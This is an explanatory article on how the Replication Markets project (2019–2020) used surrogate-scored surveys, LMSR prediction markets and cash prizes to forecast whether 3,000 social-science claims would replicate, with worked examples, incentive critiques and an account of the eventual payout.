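# How Replication Markets forecast whether social science findings would replicate: surveys, markets and cash prizes

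## The forecasting task and the monthly rounds

Replication Markets was a forecasting project that ran from August 2019 to September 2020. Its organisers asked volunteers to estimate the chance that particular findings from the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. The volunteers answered surveys and traded in prediction markets, and could win cash for good forecasts. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability.

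The project grew out of what many scientists call the replication crisis. During the 2010s, several large collaborations repeated sets of published studies, mostly in psychology and economics. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) reports that their success rates ranged from 36% to 62%. Repeating a study is slow and expensive, and nobody can do it for a whole literature. Forecasts cost far less, so it matters whether they are accurate.

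### SCORE and its teams

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the project through a programme called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which began in February 2019. The department uses social science to design plans, guide investments and model how people behave. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) quotes DARPA's concern that unreliable results could distort those plans and models. SCORE's long-term goal was software that could rate the credibility of a research claim in minutes or seconds.

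*Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021), a doctoral thesis from within the Replication Markets team, describes how the work was divided. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit in Virginia, chose the papers, extracted the claims and coordinated the replications. Two teams collected human forecasts on the same 3,000 claims: Replication Markets, led from the contractor KeyW with researchers at several universities, and repliCATS, at the University of Melbourne. Three more teams built machine-learning systems. An evaluation group at MITRE, a research organisation, checked the human forecasts against the replication results, and checked the algorithms mainly against the human forecasts. This helps explain why DARPA wanted human forecasts for every claim, including those that nobody would test.

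### What counted as a claim and as a replication

The Center for Open Science started from about 30,000 papers published in some 60 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields ranging from finance and criminology to health and education. It drew a stratified random sample of 3,000 papers and took one claim from each. SCORE defines a claim as a single concrete finding with a statistical test behind it. The Center's staff picked an empirical statement in the abstract, traced it to a hypothesis or finding in the main text, and traced that to a particular statistical result. Requiring a link to the abstract kept out side findings but did not guarantee that the claim was the paper's most important one, a standard that had proved hard to define in pretests.

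For example, an invented paper on text-message reminders and household saving states in its abstract that reminders increase saving. One of its hypotheses is that bank customers who get a weekly reminder will save more than customers who get none. The results section reports such a difference with a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if reminders had no effect. The claim is only this one difference, which could hold even if the rest of the paper were wrong.

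A direct replication of this claim would send the same reminders to new customers and run the same comparison, probably on a much larger sample. A data replication would apply the same analysis to an existing dataset, such as another bank's records. Liu and colleagues give the example of GDP figures from later years or from a different country. Either kind succeeds if the result is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and in the same direction as the original.

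The yes-or-no criterion is crude. A replication that found reminders raise saving by a third of the original amount, at p = 0.04, would count as a success, while one that found the full original effect at p = 0.06 would count as a failure. Gordon accepts that the criterion discards information about the size of effects, but defends it because people find a binary outcome easier to forecast and the contracts in these prediction markets need one to pay out.

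### Three thousand claims and few answers

Earlier replication markets had covered between 18 and about 40 findings at a time, and researchers set out to test every one. SCORE was expected to test fewer than 10% of its 3,000 claims, though estimates differed. In its preregistration, the plan it filed before collecting data, the Replication Markets team expected about 100 claims (3.3%) to get a direct replication and another 100 to get a data replication. Liu and colleagues put the number of data replications at about 150. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, expected about 5% of the claims to be tested in all.

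If claims were selected for replication at random, a forecaster who judged ten of them would have had roughly a 71% chance that none got a direct replication. Including the 100 planned data replications lowers that chance to about 50%. A prize based only on outcomes would therefore have depended mostly on luck for anyone who answered only a few questions.

The team also expected to wait about a year for the replication results, and then the pandemic delayed the replications. No outcomes were available when Gordon finished the thesis in 2021, and the Center was aiming to complete the work in 2022. The main results appeared in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reported that 151 of 274 claims, drawn from 164 papers, replicated successfully. By then SCORE was testing several claims from some papers, but the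 forecasters had judged only one claim per paper, so at most 164 of their forecasts could be checked against these results.

The Center privately drew 600 of the 3,000 papers as candidates for testing and withheld the list and the outcomes from the forecasting teams until they had submitted their scores. If the list had leaked, forecasters would have had a strong incentive to study the claims on it and neglect the others, and the scores for the untested claims would have been of little use.

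The team responded by running a survey and a market side by side. The survey used a scoring rule that needs no outcomes, so the team could award prizes each month. The market would eventually pay out only on claims that were tested.

### What four earlier studies had taught the team

Several members of the team had run forecasting studies alongside four earlier replication projects. The pooled analysis by Gordon and colleagues covers 103 findings from those projects. In the table, a forecast counts as correct if it was above 50% for a finding that replicated or below 50% for one that did not.

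| Replication project | Findings | Replicated | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The gap between 73% and 66% could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Markets did better on a finer measure, the average distance between forecast and outcome. It was 0.384 for market prices and 0.423 for survey averages, a statistically significant difference. These results supported running markets alongside surveys rather than instead of them.

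The plain average of the survey answers did worst of the four methods that Gordon and colleagues compared. Counting each answer as a yes or no vote did best among the survey methods, and giving extra weight to people whose answers varied more from finding to finding also helped. For SCORE, the team therefore planned to combine answers in several ways, including weighting them by this variation and relying on the forecasters with the best survey scores.

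Both methods were too optimistic. The average market price was 63% and the average survey answer was 61%, but 49% of the replications succeeded. This is one reason SCORE's forecasters first answered questions about overall replication rates. The team meant to use their answers to correct forecasts on individual claims.

Prices had also moved early in those markets, with about 65% of the eventual reduction in error coming within the first hour of trading. According to the pooled analysis, 90% of the reduction came within 161 hours, just under a week, but according to the preregistration, 95% came within 31 hours. Later trades seemed to add mostly noise, so the team planned to submit both the closing price and the average price over the second half of the trading period. It was doubtful that averaging would help, since smoothing the prices after the first week did not significantly improve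 accuracy in the pooled data.

Perhaps the most useful finding was that original results with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the rest about 28% of the time. Someone who bet that the first group would replicate and the second would not, without reading the papers, would have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the markets were. In SCORE, the team therefore based each market's opening price on the claim's original p-value, with 80% for the strongest results, 40% for a middle group and 30% for the weakest. The market for the invented reminder study, with p = 0.03, would have opened at 30%, and traders would have had to improve on that forecast.

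### How a round worked

Forecasting began with a round about replication rates in general. It had 12 questions: one on SCORE as a whole, six on groups of disciplines and five on two-year publication periods. The survey ran from 12 to 18 August 2019 and the market from 19 to 25 August.

Ten regular rounds were to follow, each on about 300 claims. Round 1 opened on 9 September 2019 with a week of surveys, followed by two weeks of trading from 16 September. A new round started every four weeks, which left the fourth week free, and the team planned to finish Round 10 on 31 May 2020.

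During survey week a forecaster received a batch of ten claims, from a single journal where feasible, in a field that matched the interests they had declared on signing up. Those who finished a batch could take another. For each claim the page showed a summary and the key statistics, with a link to the full paper. In Rounds 1 to 5 seven questions followed:

1. How likely is it that a high-power direct replication (one large enough to detect a real effect reliably) would find a significant effect in the same direction?
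2. What fraction of participants will answer more than 50% to question 1?
3. How likely is it that a data replication would succeed?
4. What fraction of participants will give an estimate above 50%? (The team evidently meant this one to refer to question 3, although the wording in the preregistration repeats "Question 1".)
5. How plausible is the claim in itself, leaving aside how the study was done?
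6. Is the claim less likely than average, about as likely, or more likely to be chosen for direct replication?
7. Is there anything else the team should know, such as an error in the summary?

Only the answers to questions 1 and 3 could earn money. When trading opened, the same kind of summary appeared next to a price, and every trader could trade on all 300 claims in the round. Traders could also record their private estimate of the chance of replication in a box on the market page.

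The team ran the survey before the market and hid participants' answers from one another to keep their judgements independent. If trading had come first, respondents could have copied the market price into the survey, and 20 answers might have held little more information than one. Independence was especially important because each person's answers were scored against those of others. The team withheld the survey prizes until the round's market had closed, so that news of who had scored well could not affect trading.

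The repliCATS team instead had its forecasters work in groups of four to six. Each member made a private estimate, saw and discussed the others' estimates and reasons, and then made a second private estimate. The team combined these second estimates mathematically. Discussion can bring out a flaw that only one reader has noticed, but it can also pull everyone towards the same mistake. Because both teams forecast the same 3,000 claims, SCORE could compare the two approaches.

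### How practice departed from the plan

The rounds were less regular than planned. Round 2 covered only 200 claims, according to Liu and colleagues. A larger change began in December 2019, when the evaluation group proposed judging the forecasts against data replications as well as direct ones. The team amended its preregistration on 1 February 2020, before Round 6. Contracts from Rounds 1 to 5 would still pay only if a claim got a direct replication, while contracts from Round 6 onwards would pay on either kind. Prices of 60% in Round 3 and Round 7 were therefore forecasts of slightly different events, and the team planned extra statistical checks for a break between the two sets of rounds.

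The team also shortened the survey at the same point. After five rounds, it had found little evidence that people distinguished between the types of replication in their answers, so it dropped questions 3, 4 and 6 and reworded the first question to ask about replication in general. The team had also described the types inconsistently. In the amendment, it called the old second category a re-analysis of the original data, but question 3 had asked about a similar dataset that already existed.

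After the Round 6 surveys closed, the market had to wait for a further ethics review, so trading did not start until 13 April 2020. It ended on 27 April. With four rounds still to come, the original end date of 31 May was no longer feasible.

In August and September 2020 the team also ran an extra round on 100 social and behavioural claims related to COVID-19, separate from the original 3,000. As in the regular rounds, a week of surveys came first, but the market then stayed open for four weeks instead of two. The Center for Open Science expected to test 20 to 50 of these claims, a far higher share than in any regular round, mostly through data replications. Forecasting ended on 28 September 2020.

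## The survey: paying for forecasts before the answers are known

Each forecaster who finished a batch had given the team ten probabilities, and the team wanted to pay the best forecasters within weeks. This would have been easy if the replication results had been available. Forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim replicates and 0.49 if it does not. The Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means that people expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes a claim has a 70% chance of replicating expects a score of 0.21 if they answer 70% and 0.25 if they answer 90%.

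Most of SCORE's claims would never get a result. One approach in such cases is peer prediction, which rewards people for agreeing with one another. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, note that this measures agreement rather than accuracy, and that participants do best by being honest only if the others are honest too. They proposed surrogate scoring rules instead, and the team, which included both of them, adopted these for the survey. Surrogate scoring rules also start from other people's answers, but correct for how often those answers mislead.

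### Scoring against a stand-in

The rule needs a stand-in for the missing outcome. In the basic version, the scorer picks another participant who judged the same claim and uses their answer to draw the stand-in at random. If that participant answered 60%, the stand-in has a 60% chance of being "replicates".

Stand-ins are often wrong, and two error rates describe how. The first, e0, is the chance that the stand-in is "replicates" when the claim would in fact fail. The second, e1, is the chance that it is "fails" when the claim would in fact replicate. Write S(p, 1) for the Brier score of a forecast p if the claim replicates, and S(p, 0) for its score if the claim fails. The formula in Liu and colleagues then gives these corrected scores:

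- Stand-in "replicates": [(1 − e0) × S(p, 1) − e1 × S(p, 0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)
- Stand-in "fails": [(1 − e1) × S(p, 0) − e0 × S(p, 1)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

Suppose the forecast is 0.7, e0 is 0.2 and e1 is 0.3. The corrected score is (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.3 × 0.49) / 0.5 = −0.15 if the stand-in is "replicates", and (0.7 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.5 = 0.65 if it is "fails". Neither number is a possible Brier score for this forecast, but they average out correctly:

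| True outcome | Chance of −0.15 | Chance of 0.65 | Average corrected score | True Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim would replicate | 70% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Claim would fail | 20% | 80% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The correction makes scores noisier, so luck can easily outweigh skill over ten claims. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the gap between the two possible scores, from 0.40 to 0.80. With error rates of 0.40 and 0.45, the gap would be almost seven times its original size. If the two rates add up to 1, the stand-in contains no information.

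According to the preregistration in Gordon, the team removed one source of luck by averaging the two corrected scores, weighted by the mean answer on the claim, instead of tossing the coin. If the mean was 55%, the forecast of 0.7 received 0.55 × (−0.15) + 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.21.

### Estimating the error rates

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2023) work out the error rates from how often participants agree, without knowing any outcomes. They take three people's answers on every claim and turn each answer into a yes or a no with a weighted coin. They then count how often the first is a yes, how often the first two are both yes, and how often all three are.

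Suppose the counts come to 40%, 22% and 14.2% of claims. If the answers had nothing in common, the first two would both be yes on only 16% of claims (0.4 × 0.4). The method attributes the extra agreement to the truth. If r is the share of claims that would replicate, then:

- r(1 − e1) + (1 − r)e0 = 0.40
- r(1 − e1)² + (1 − r)e0² = 0.22
- r(1 − e1)³ + (1 − r)e0³ = 0.142

One solution is r = 0.4, e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.3. Its mirror image, r = 0.6, e0 = 0.7 and e1 = 0.8, is also a solution, in which people tend to believe the opposite of the truth. Counting agreement among four or more people does not help choose between them. Liu, Wang and Chen therefore require the organiser to know whether more or fewer than half of the claims would replicate. That is hard to judge here, because 49% of the findings in the four earlier projects had replicated. But an organiser who assumes that the crowd does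 better than chance can discard the mirror image, because its error rates add up to more than 1.

The method also assumes that the claims are alike before anyone reads them, so that the same error rates apply to all of them, and that each person approaches every claim in the same way. Drawing a batch from a single journal helps with the first assumption. The independence assumption is harder to meet. It requires that once the true outcome is fixed, one person's answer gives no further information about another's. In SCORE, everyone saw the same summary and p-value. If they all relied on the p-value, they would have agreed even where it was misleading, and the method would have treated that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

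If the assumptions hold and there are enough claims and participants, an honest answer earns the best expected score. This is true whatever the others do, even if they answer dishonestly, as long as their average answer still contains some information about the truth.

### The monthly prizes

Each batch had a prize pool of $160. The best forecaster received $80, the second $40, and the third and fourth $20 each. A full round had about 30 batches and paid out about $4,800. The opening survey on general replication rates had its own pool of $960, which the team divided among the top 24 participants. From February 2020, forecasters had to complete at least nine claims in a batch to win a prize.

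The team paid survey winners after each round's market had closed. Liu and colleagues worried that people would lose interest if they had to wait for the replications.

On the day the first regular survey opened, the team changed the score that determined payments. It kept the surrogate correction but replaced the Brier score with a rank-sum score, citing recent theoretical findings that this should perform better. A rank-sum score depends only on how a person ranks the claims, and is higher when claims that replicate rank above claims that fail. For a given set of claims, it is a rescaled version of that person's AUC, the chance that they gave a randomly chosen claim that replicated a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that failed. SCORE's evaluators planned to use a measure closely related to AUC as their main one, so the prizes rewarded roughly what DARPA intended to check.

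The change meant that someone who answered 90%, 80% and 70% on three claims would earn the same as someone who answered 30%, 20% and 10%. The prizes gave forecasters no reason to get the overall level of their forecasts right, even though survey answers in the earlier projects had been about 12 points too high on average.

Fixed prizes for the top four also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. The theory concerns a forecaster's expected score, but winning a prize depends on beating other forecasters. Someone who ranks the claims much as everyone else does will seldom come first, so they have some reason to gamble on an unusual ranking.

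Liu, Wang and Chen tested how well surrogate scores identified good forecasters, using 14 datasets with known outcomes that covered geopolitical forecasts, trivia and the prices of artworks. On nine of them, people's surrogate scores correlated very strongly with their true scores (above 0.8). Identifying the very best forecasters was harder. Only about 40% of the people whom the surrogate Brier score placed in the top 10% were there by their true score, although that is four times what chance would give.

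Conditions in SCORE were probably less favourable than in these tests, which left out anyone who had answered fewer than 15 questions, whereas a Replication Markets prize could depend on a single batch of ten. When the researchers reduced the data to four or five answers per question, the correlations fell but stayed above 0.5 in at least half of the datasets.

The only check available within SCORE at the time was a comparison with the market. Liu and colleagues found that survey forecasts weighted by surrogate scores correlated strongly with market prices, but said they could not claim much about whether they had found the real experts. The comparison is weak evidence because traders saw the same summaries and p-values as survey respondents and could have made the same mistakes.

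### From answers to confidence scores

The survey also had to produce forecasts for DARPA. The team submitted ten confidence scores for each claim, and in the final version of the plan, five of these came from the survey alone. Those five did not include the plain average of the answers, which the team kept for comparison.

Two of the five methods used surrogate scores to choose whose forecasts to average. For each claim, the team averaged the answers of the forecasters with the best records so far, using the top 10% of those who had judged the claim, or the top five if that was more. One method ranked forecasters by the surrogate Brier score and the other by the surrogate rank-sum score.

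A third score adjusted the rank-sum version for the claim's p-value, field and year of publication. Suppose forecasts for claims with weak p-values were typically 45%, while earlier projects suggested that 30% of such claims would replicate. The adjustment would lower every forecast in that group by the same amount on the log-odds scale, which keeps the results between 0 and 100%. A forecast of 60% would become 44%.

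This adjustment was too large at first because the three corrections overlapped. In the market's version of the score, they lowered the average forecast from about 50% to 35%, when the opening round had suggested about 45%. In April 2020 the team subtracted the average correction from both the market and survey versions. This fixed the problem, but the adjustment could then only move claims relative to one another and no longer corrected for general optimism.

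The fourth score gave more weight to people whose answers varied more within a batch, a method that had helped in the earlier projects. Someone who alternated between 20% and 80% got nine times the weight of someone who alternated between 40% and 60%.

The fifth used the "surprisingly popular" idea, which treats an answer as more credible if it is more common than people expected. The question about how many participants would answer above 50% measured that expectation. The team doubled the mean forecast, subtracted the mean answer to that question, and used the result as the chance that the stand-in was "replicates". It then scored forecasters against this stand-in and averaged the answers of the best ones, as before.

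The formula compares a probability with a share of people, which are different kinds of quantity. If everyone answers 60% and correctly expects everyone else to answer above 50%, the stand-in's chance of "replicates" falls to 20% (2 × 60% − 100%), even though the answers surprise nobody.

A further confidence score combined the adjusted survey forecast with the adjusted market forecast. The two were to count equally once a claim had 16 survey answers and 25 trades, with less weight for whichever fell short. (The printed formula takes the larger of two numbers where the team evidently meant the smaller.)

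### Is it a beauty contest?

In May 2020 Nuño Sempere, who had taken part in the surveys, complained in *Forecasting Newsletter* that respondents were forecasting the result of the market that followed, not whether the findings would replicate. The economist John Maynard Keynes had made a similar point about picking shares, which he compared to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose.

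Charles Twardy, who led the project, replied online that the survey scores did not depend on the market. Respondents were forecasting the best estimate that the algorithm could extract from the independent surveys. He accepted that this was "potentially a Keynesian beauty contest, though it takes some doing". He argued that defeating the algorithm would in theory take a lot of coordination, so the truth was "probably a good bet".

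The error rates from the earlier example show when each of them is right. A forecaster who gives a claim a 20% chance of replicating, and has no other clue to what people will say, should expect the stand-in to be "replicates" 30% of the time (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2). Correcting for the error rates turns that 30% back into 20%, so under the Brier version the forecaster's best answer is their honest 20%.

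Now suppose the same forecaster can tell that the average answer will be 60%, perhaps because the finding is famous. The correction turns 60% into 80%, so 80% becomes the best answer, with a score of 0.16. The honest answer of 20% gets a worse score, 0.52. The forecaster therefore scores better by guessing what others will say, and better still by exaggerating that guess. Under the rank-sum version that the team used for payments, the same forecaster would do best to rank the claims in the order they expect from the crowd.

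The guarantee of honest answers therefore depends on people being unable to predict the crowd's answers from anything other than the truth. Liu, Wang and Chen assume they can't. They state that if participants can coordinate on such "side information", no method can guarantee honest answers without access to the outcomes.

Twardy's reply focuses on deliberate coordination, but participants could also coordinate without planning to, by following a cue they could all see, such as the p-value on the survey page. This cue probably did limited harm, since p-values had been good predictors of replication and following them would often have moved an answer towards the truth. Participants who had found a serious flaw in a study with a very low p-value had the most to lose, so the scoring gave them a reason to withhold the kind of knowledge a survey is supposed to collect.

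### The attack in Round 8

In Round 8 the team also discovered what Twardy called a coordinated "attack", which accounted for about a third of the surveys.

A group of that size could seriously distort the forecast. In a batch with 18 respondents, for example, six might be working together. If the 12 honest respondents average 35% on a claim and the other six all answer 95%, the overall mean rises to 55%, which makes high answers look more accurate than they are. If the six then got the best surrogate scores, they could fill all five places among the chosen forecasters, and the submitted forecast would be 95%.

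The actual effect was smaller than the team had feared, which is mild evidence that the algorithm could withstand manipulation. Even so, according to Twardy, some forecasts would have changed and the attackers would have won some prizes if the team had not noticed them. Twardy gave no figures for either.

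## The market: prices, points and payouts

Unlike survey respondents, traders earned points only if a replication took place and came out the way they had bet, so they gained nothing by following a crowd that was wrong. But the team expected only about ten of the roughly 300 claims in each round to resolve, so it needed rules that gave traders a reason to care about the rest.

### Shares and prices

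Every claim had Yes shares and No shares. If a replication succeeded, each Yes share paid 1 point and each No share paid nothing, and if it failed, the payouts were reversed. If no replication took place, neither kind of share paid anything.

Traders did not have to find a partner for each trade, which would have been difficult with 300 claims open at once. They dealt with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at prices that follow a formula. Gordon gives the formula as the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), with base 2 and b = 100. The program keeps a running total:

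C = b × log2(2^(qY/b) + 2^(qN/b))

Here qY and qN are the numbers of Yes and No shares sold so far. A trade costs the value of C after the trade minus its value before. The current price of a Yes share is 2^(qY/b) divided by the sum inside the brackets. It rises as people buy Yes shares and falls as they buy No shares. The Yes and No prices always add up to 1.

In a made-up example, the claim that people who sleep badly take more risks has a Yes price of 0.40. The program can produce this price by starting its count at 58.5 No shares and zero Yes shares, so C is 132.2. A trader who thinks the claim has a 60% chance of replicating buys 117 Yes shares. This raises C to 190.7 and the price to 0.60, so the trade costs 58.5 points, an average of 0.50 per share. If the claim replicates, the trader receives 117 points. If it fails to replicate, or if nobody tests it, the trader loses the 58.5 points.

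The liquidity parameter b determines how far a given number of points moves the price. If b had been 10, the same move would have taken about 6 points, and one careless trader could have moved dozens of prices. With b = 1,000 it would have taken 585 points, more than anyone had.

Each trader received 300 points a round, plus a bonus of up to 30% for contributing to the surveys and the market. With 300 claims in the market, one trader could correct only a small part of it. The 300 points were enough to move the prices of five claims from 0.40 to 0.60, or six with the full bonus. Moving the price of the sleep claim from 0.40 to 0.42 took only five points, so a trader could instead make sixty trades of that size.

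In a blog post of advice to forecasters, Twardy wrote that raising a price by 3 points ten times is cheaper than raising it by 30 points once. Under the formula alone, the two cost the same. The saving comes from other traders, who may push the price back down between purchases and let the buyer get more cheap shares.

### Where prices started

According to Twardy, the simple p-value rule used to set the opening prices had been right 60–70% of the time. The table lists the rule's cut-offs and the most points traders could gain in total on a claim, which they would earn by moving the price all the way to the correct answer.

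| Original p-value | Opening Yes price | Largest joint gain if it replicates | Largest joint gain if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.80 | 32 points | 232 points |
| Above 0.001, up to 0.01 | 0.40 | 132 points | 74 points |
| Above 0.01 | 0.30 | 174 points | 51 points |

Traders could therefore gain most where the p-value was misleading. If a result had a tiny p-value, they could earn up to seven times as much by correctly betting that it would fail to replicate as by correctly betting that it would replicate.

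The team had planned to open each market at the survey forecast, but used the p-value rule instead because the original plan made the experiment too messy. With survey-based opening prices, an accurate closing price might have reflected good trading or just a good survey, and errors in the survey would have carried over into the market.

### From prices to a forecast

A single late trade can distort the last price before closing, which is the obvious choice of forecast. Twardy admitted that the markets were noisy, and recalled that a trader on SciCast, an earlier forecasting platform, had made much of their money with a simple bot that reversed half of each wild trade by a new account.

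The team therefore averaged prices over the second half of trading, weighting each price by how long it lasted and starting from the last trade before the midpoint. Suppose the price of the sleep claim moves to 0.50 on day 6, to 0.60 on day 10 and to 0.90 on day 13, and trading closes on day 14. The average is (4 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.90) / 8 = 0.59, while the closing price is 0.90.

Averaging reduces the harm from a mistaken late trade, but it also gives less weight to new information that arrives late. If the trader on day 13 had found a decisive reason to trust the study, 0.90 would have been the better forecast. For the COVID-19 claims, the team averaged prices over only the last week of the four-week trading period.

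### Paying only for tested claims

A trader who thinks the sleep claim has a 60% chance of replicating would value a Yes share at 0.60 points if the claim were certain to be tested. With a 1-in-30 chance of a test, the expected payoff is 0.02 points, far below the price of 0.40. If points had been worth keeping, traders would not have bought shares.

The team solved this by cancelling any points that traders had not invested when the market closed. Traders then only had to compare shares with each other, rather than with the points needed to buy them. The 1-in-30 chance applied to every claim, so it reduced the value of all shares equally.

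Liu and colleagues describe a more general solution, the decision market, which combines a set of prediction markets with a rule that gives each study a known chance of being selected for testing. Shares in studies that are not selected pay nothing, and the payoffs on a selected study are divided by its chance of selection. At a chance of 1 in 30, a winning share would pay 30 points instead of 1. A share with a 60% chance of winning if its study is tested would then have an expected payoff of 0.60 points, so traders can treat every study as if it were certain to be tested.

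This scaling is unnecessary when the chances are equal. Multiplying every payoff by 30 would give each trader 30 times as many points, but the cash prizes depended on each trader's proportion of the total, which would stay the same. The team could therefore pay 1 point per winning share and still call the arrangement equivalent to a decision market.

The equivalence fails if traders can guess which claims the Center for Open Science will test. Suppose they think the sleep claim has a 10% chance of being tested, because testing it takes only an online questionnaire. They give a 1% chance to another invented claim, that pupils in small classes do better in later life, because repeating that study would take years.

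One trader believes that the sleep claim, priced at 0.40, has a 50% chance of replicating and that the class-size claim, priced at 0.80, has a 30% chance. By these estimates, the sleep price is off by 10 percentage points and the class-size price by 50, so correcting the class-size price would improve the market far more. But the sleep claim has a 10% chance of selection, and the class-size claim has a 1% chance. A point spent on Yes shares in the sleep claim therefore has an expected payoff of 0.125 points (0.10 × 0.5 / 0.4), while a point spent on No shares in the class-size claim has an expected payoff of 0.035 points (0.01 × 0.7 / 0.2). The trader does better by buying the sleep shares, which leaves the larger error uncorrected. Dividing each payoff by the claim's chance of selection would raise the expected payoffs to 1.25 and 3.5 points, and the trader would then do better by buying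 the class-size shares.

SCORE drew its candidates at random, but whether anyone could repeat a study also depended on its cost and on access to data. From Round 6, when data replications also counted, traders had an extra reason to favour claims for which similar datasets were easy to find. In Rounds 1 to 5, the team asked survey respondents which claims were more likely than average to be chosen, and it planned to check whether traders held more shares in the claims that were later tested.

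Even with equal chances, luck played a large part. Someone who put all their points into five claims had about an 84% chance that none of them would be tested, and would then earn nothing for the round. Spreading the points over sixty claims reduced that chance to about 13%.

### A later test of decision markets

SCORE's prices had no influence on which claims the Center tested. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used prices to choose most of the studies they repeated. They invited researchers to trade on whether each of 41 social science experiments would replicate. The experiments had all recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 162 traders made 4,412 trades, knowing that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest closing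 prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the other 17.

Without the random draw, a study with a middling price would have had no chance of paying out, and traders would have ignored it or tried to push its price into the top or bottom group. The draw gave such a study a 2-in-17 chance of selection, and its payoffs were multiplied by 8.5, the inverse of that chance.

Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 10 replicated (83%), compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest prices (33%). Traders evidently had some ability to tell which studies would replicate, but the groups were small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 52% to 98% for the top group and from 10% to 65% for the bottom group. Because the difference had a p-value of 0.036, the researchers called it only "suggestive evidence".

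The experiment was also an easier setting than SCORE. Holzmeister and colleagues tested 26 of their 41 studies, so traders could expect most of their bets to count. Their result supports the principle of decision markets, but it does not show that people will study a claim carefully when it has a 1 in 30 chance of being tested.

### Turning points into dollars

The team set aside about $9,000 for each round of trading, or $900 for each of the ten claims it expected to resolve. Traders shared this pool in proportion to the points their investments earned. The opening market, on general replication rates, had a pool of $4,320. Traders in it had 100 points, all 12 questions started at a price of 0.50, and each was to pay out at the replication rate eventually observed.

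Suppose traders earn a total of 6,000 points from the tested claims in a round. Each point is then worth $1.50, and the trader with 117 winning shares in the sleep claim receives $175.50. If other people had traded better and raised the total to 9,000 points, the same shares would have been worth $117.

Twardy told forecasters that many of them could win. In horse betting, one gambler's gain is another's loss, but in Replication Markets, ten people could all push a price towards the correct outcome and all gain points, because "the points come from the market maker". But once the organisers had fixed the prize pool, each extra point one trader earned reduced the dollar value of everyone else's points. Holzmeister and colleagues avoided this by giving each trader 100 tokens with a stated value of $50.

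A shared pool also slightly favours unpopular bets. A point is worth more when few others have won, so a winning bet against the crowd earns more dollars than a bet with the crowd that wins the same number of points. This would hardly matter with hundreds of tested claims, but only about ten were tested in each round, so the result of one heavily traded claim could noticeably change the value of a point.

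### How traders would spend scarce points

Cancelling idle points kept people trading, but it also affected the prices. This effect follows from the pricing formula, though the preregistration does not discuss it.

In an ordinary market, a trader with plenty of money buys shares until the price equals the probability they assign to the outcome, because until then they expect each share to pay more than it costs. A trader who is short of points, and who loses any left unspent, instead wants the highest expected payoff per point. If all claims are equally likely to be tested, that means buying the shares with the highest ratio of estimated probability to price.

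Suppose a trader thinks the invented study of savings reminders, which opened at 0.30, has a 60% chance of replicating, and the class-size claim, priced at 0.80, has a 90% chance. Belief divided by price is 2.0 for the reminder claim and 1.125 for the class-size claim, so the trader buys the reminder claim first. Spending 58.5 points on it raises its price to 0.53 and lowers its ratio to 1.125, which makes the two claims equally attractive.

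If the trader believes these two claims have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.90 but has at most 58.5 points to spend on them, the market closes at prices of 0.53 and 0.80. Moving both prices to match the trader's beliefs would have taken 181 points, well over half the monthly budget. Closing prices would therefore often have reflected only part of what traders knew, especially for claims that already had high prices.

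The rule has the opposite effect on a trader with points to spare. Someone with an opinion on only these two claims might put all 300 points into Yes shares, because even an overpriced share is worth more than a cancelled point. That would push the prices past the trader's own beliefs, to 0.63 and 0.95. A trader who understood the formula could use up the spare points without moving the price by buying equal numbers of Yes and No shares in a claim, if the platform allowed it.

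### The payout

The team had planned to pay the market prizes at the end of the project, once the replication results were in. In April 2020, just before trading opened in Round 6, it changed that round's prize pool to $750 per resolved claim and said it expected about 125 claims to resolve under the wider definition of replication. That number presumably covered more than one round, since 125 resolved claims in Round 6 alone would have made the pool almost $94,000.

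In the plan for the COVID-19 round, the team still expected results by 30 November 2020. The payout came about a year after that date, and more than two years after the first regular round. In November 2021, *Forecasting Newsletter* reported that Replication Markets was paying out $142,000 in market prizes on 121 resolved questions. These included the 12 general questions and 30 COVID-19 claims, which leaves 79 of the roughly 3,000 regular claims.

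The total prize money was more than the original plan implied. That plan came to about $103,000, with $9,000 for each of ten regular rounds, $4,320 for the opening market and $9,000 for the COVID-19 market. If the team kept to the planned pools for the opening market and the COVID-19 claims, it paid about $1,600 for each regular claim that resolved, instead of the $900 it had first announced.

The delay also removed a usual strength of markets, which is that traders who are often right grow richer and gain more influence over prices, while those who are often wrong run out of money. In Replication Markets, no results arrived between rounds, so everyone started each month with the same 300 points, and the bonus depended on taking part rather than on being right. A trader known as "unipedal" made this criticism after the payout. The same trader had reported in *What's Wrong with Social Science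 and How to Fix It* finishing first in six of the ten market rounds.

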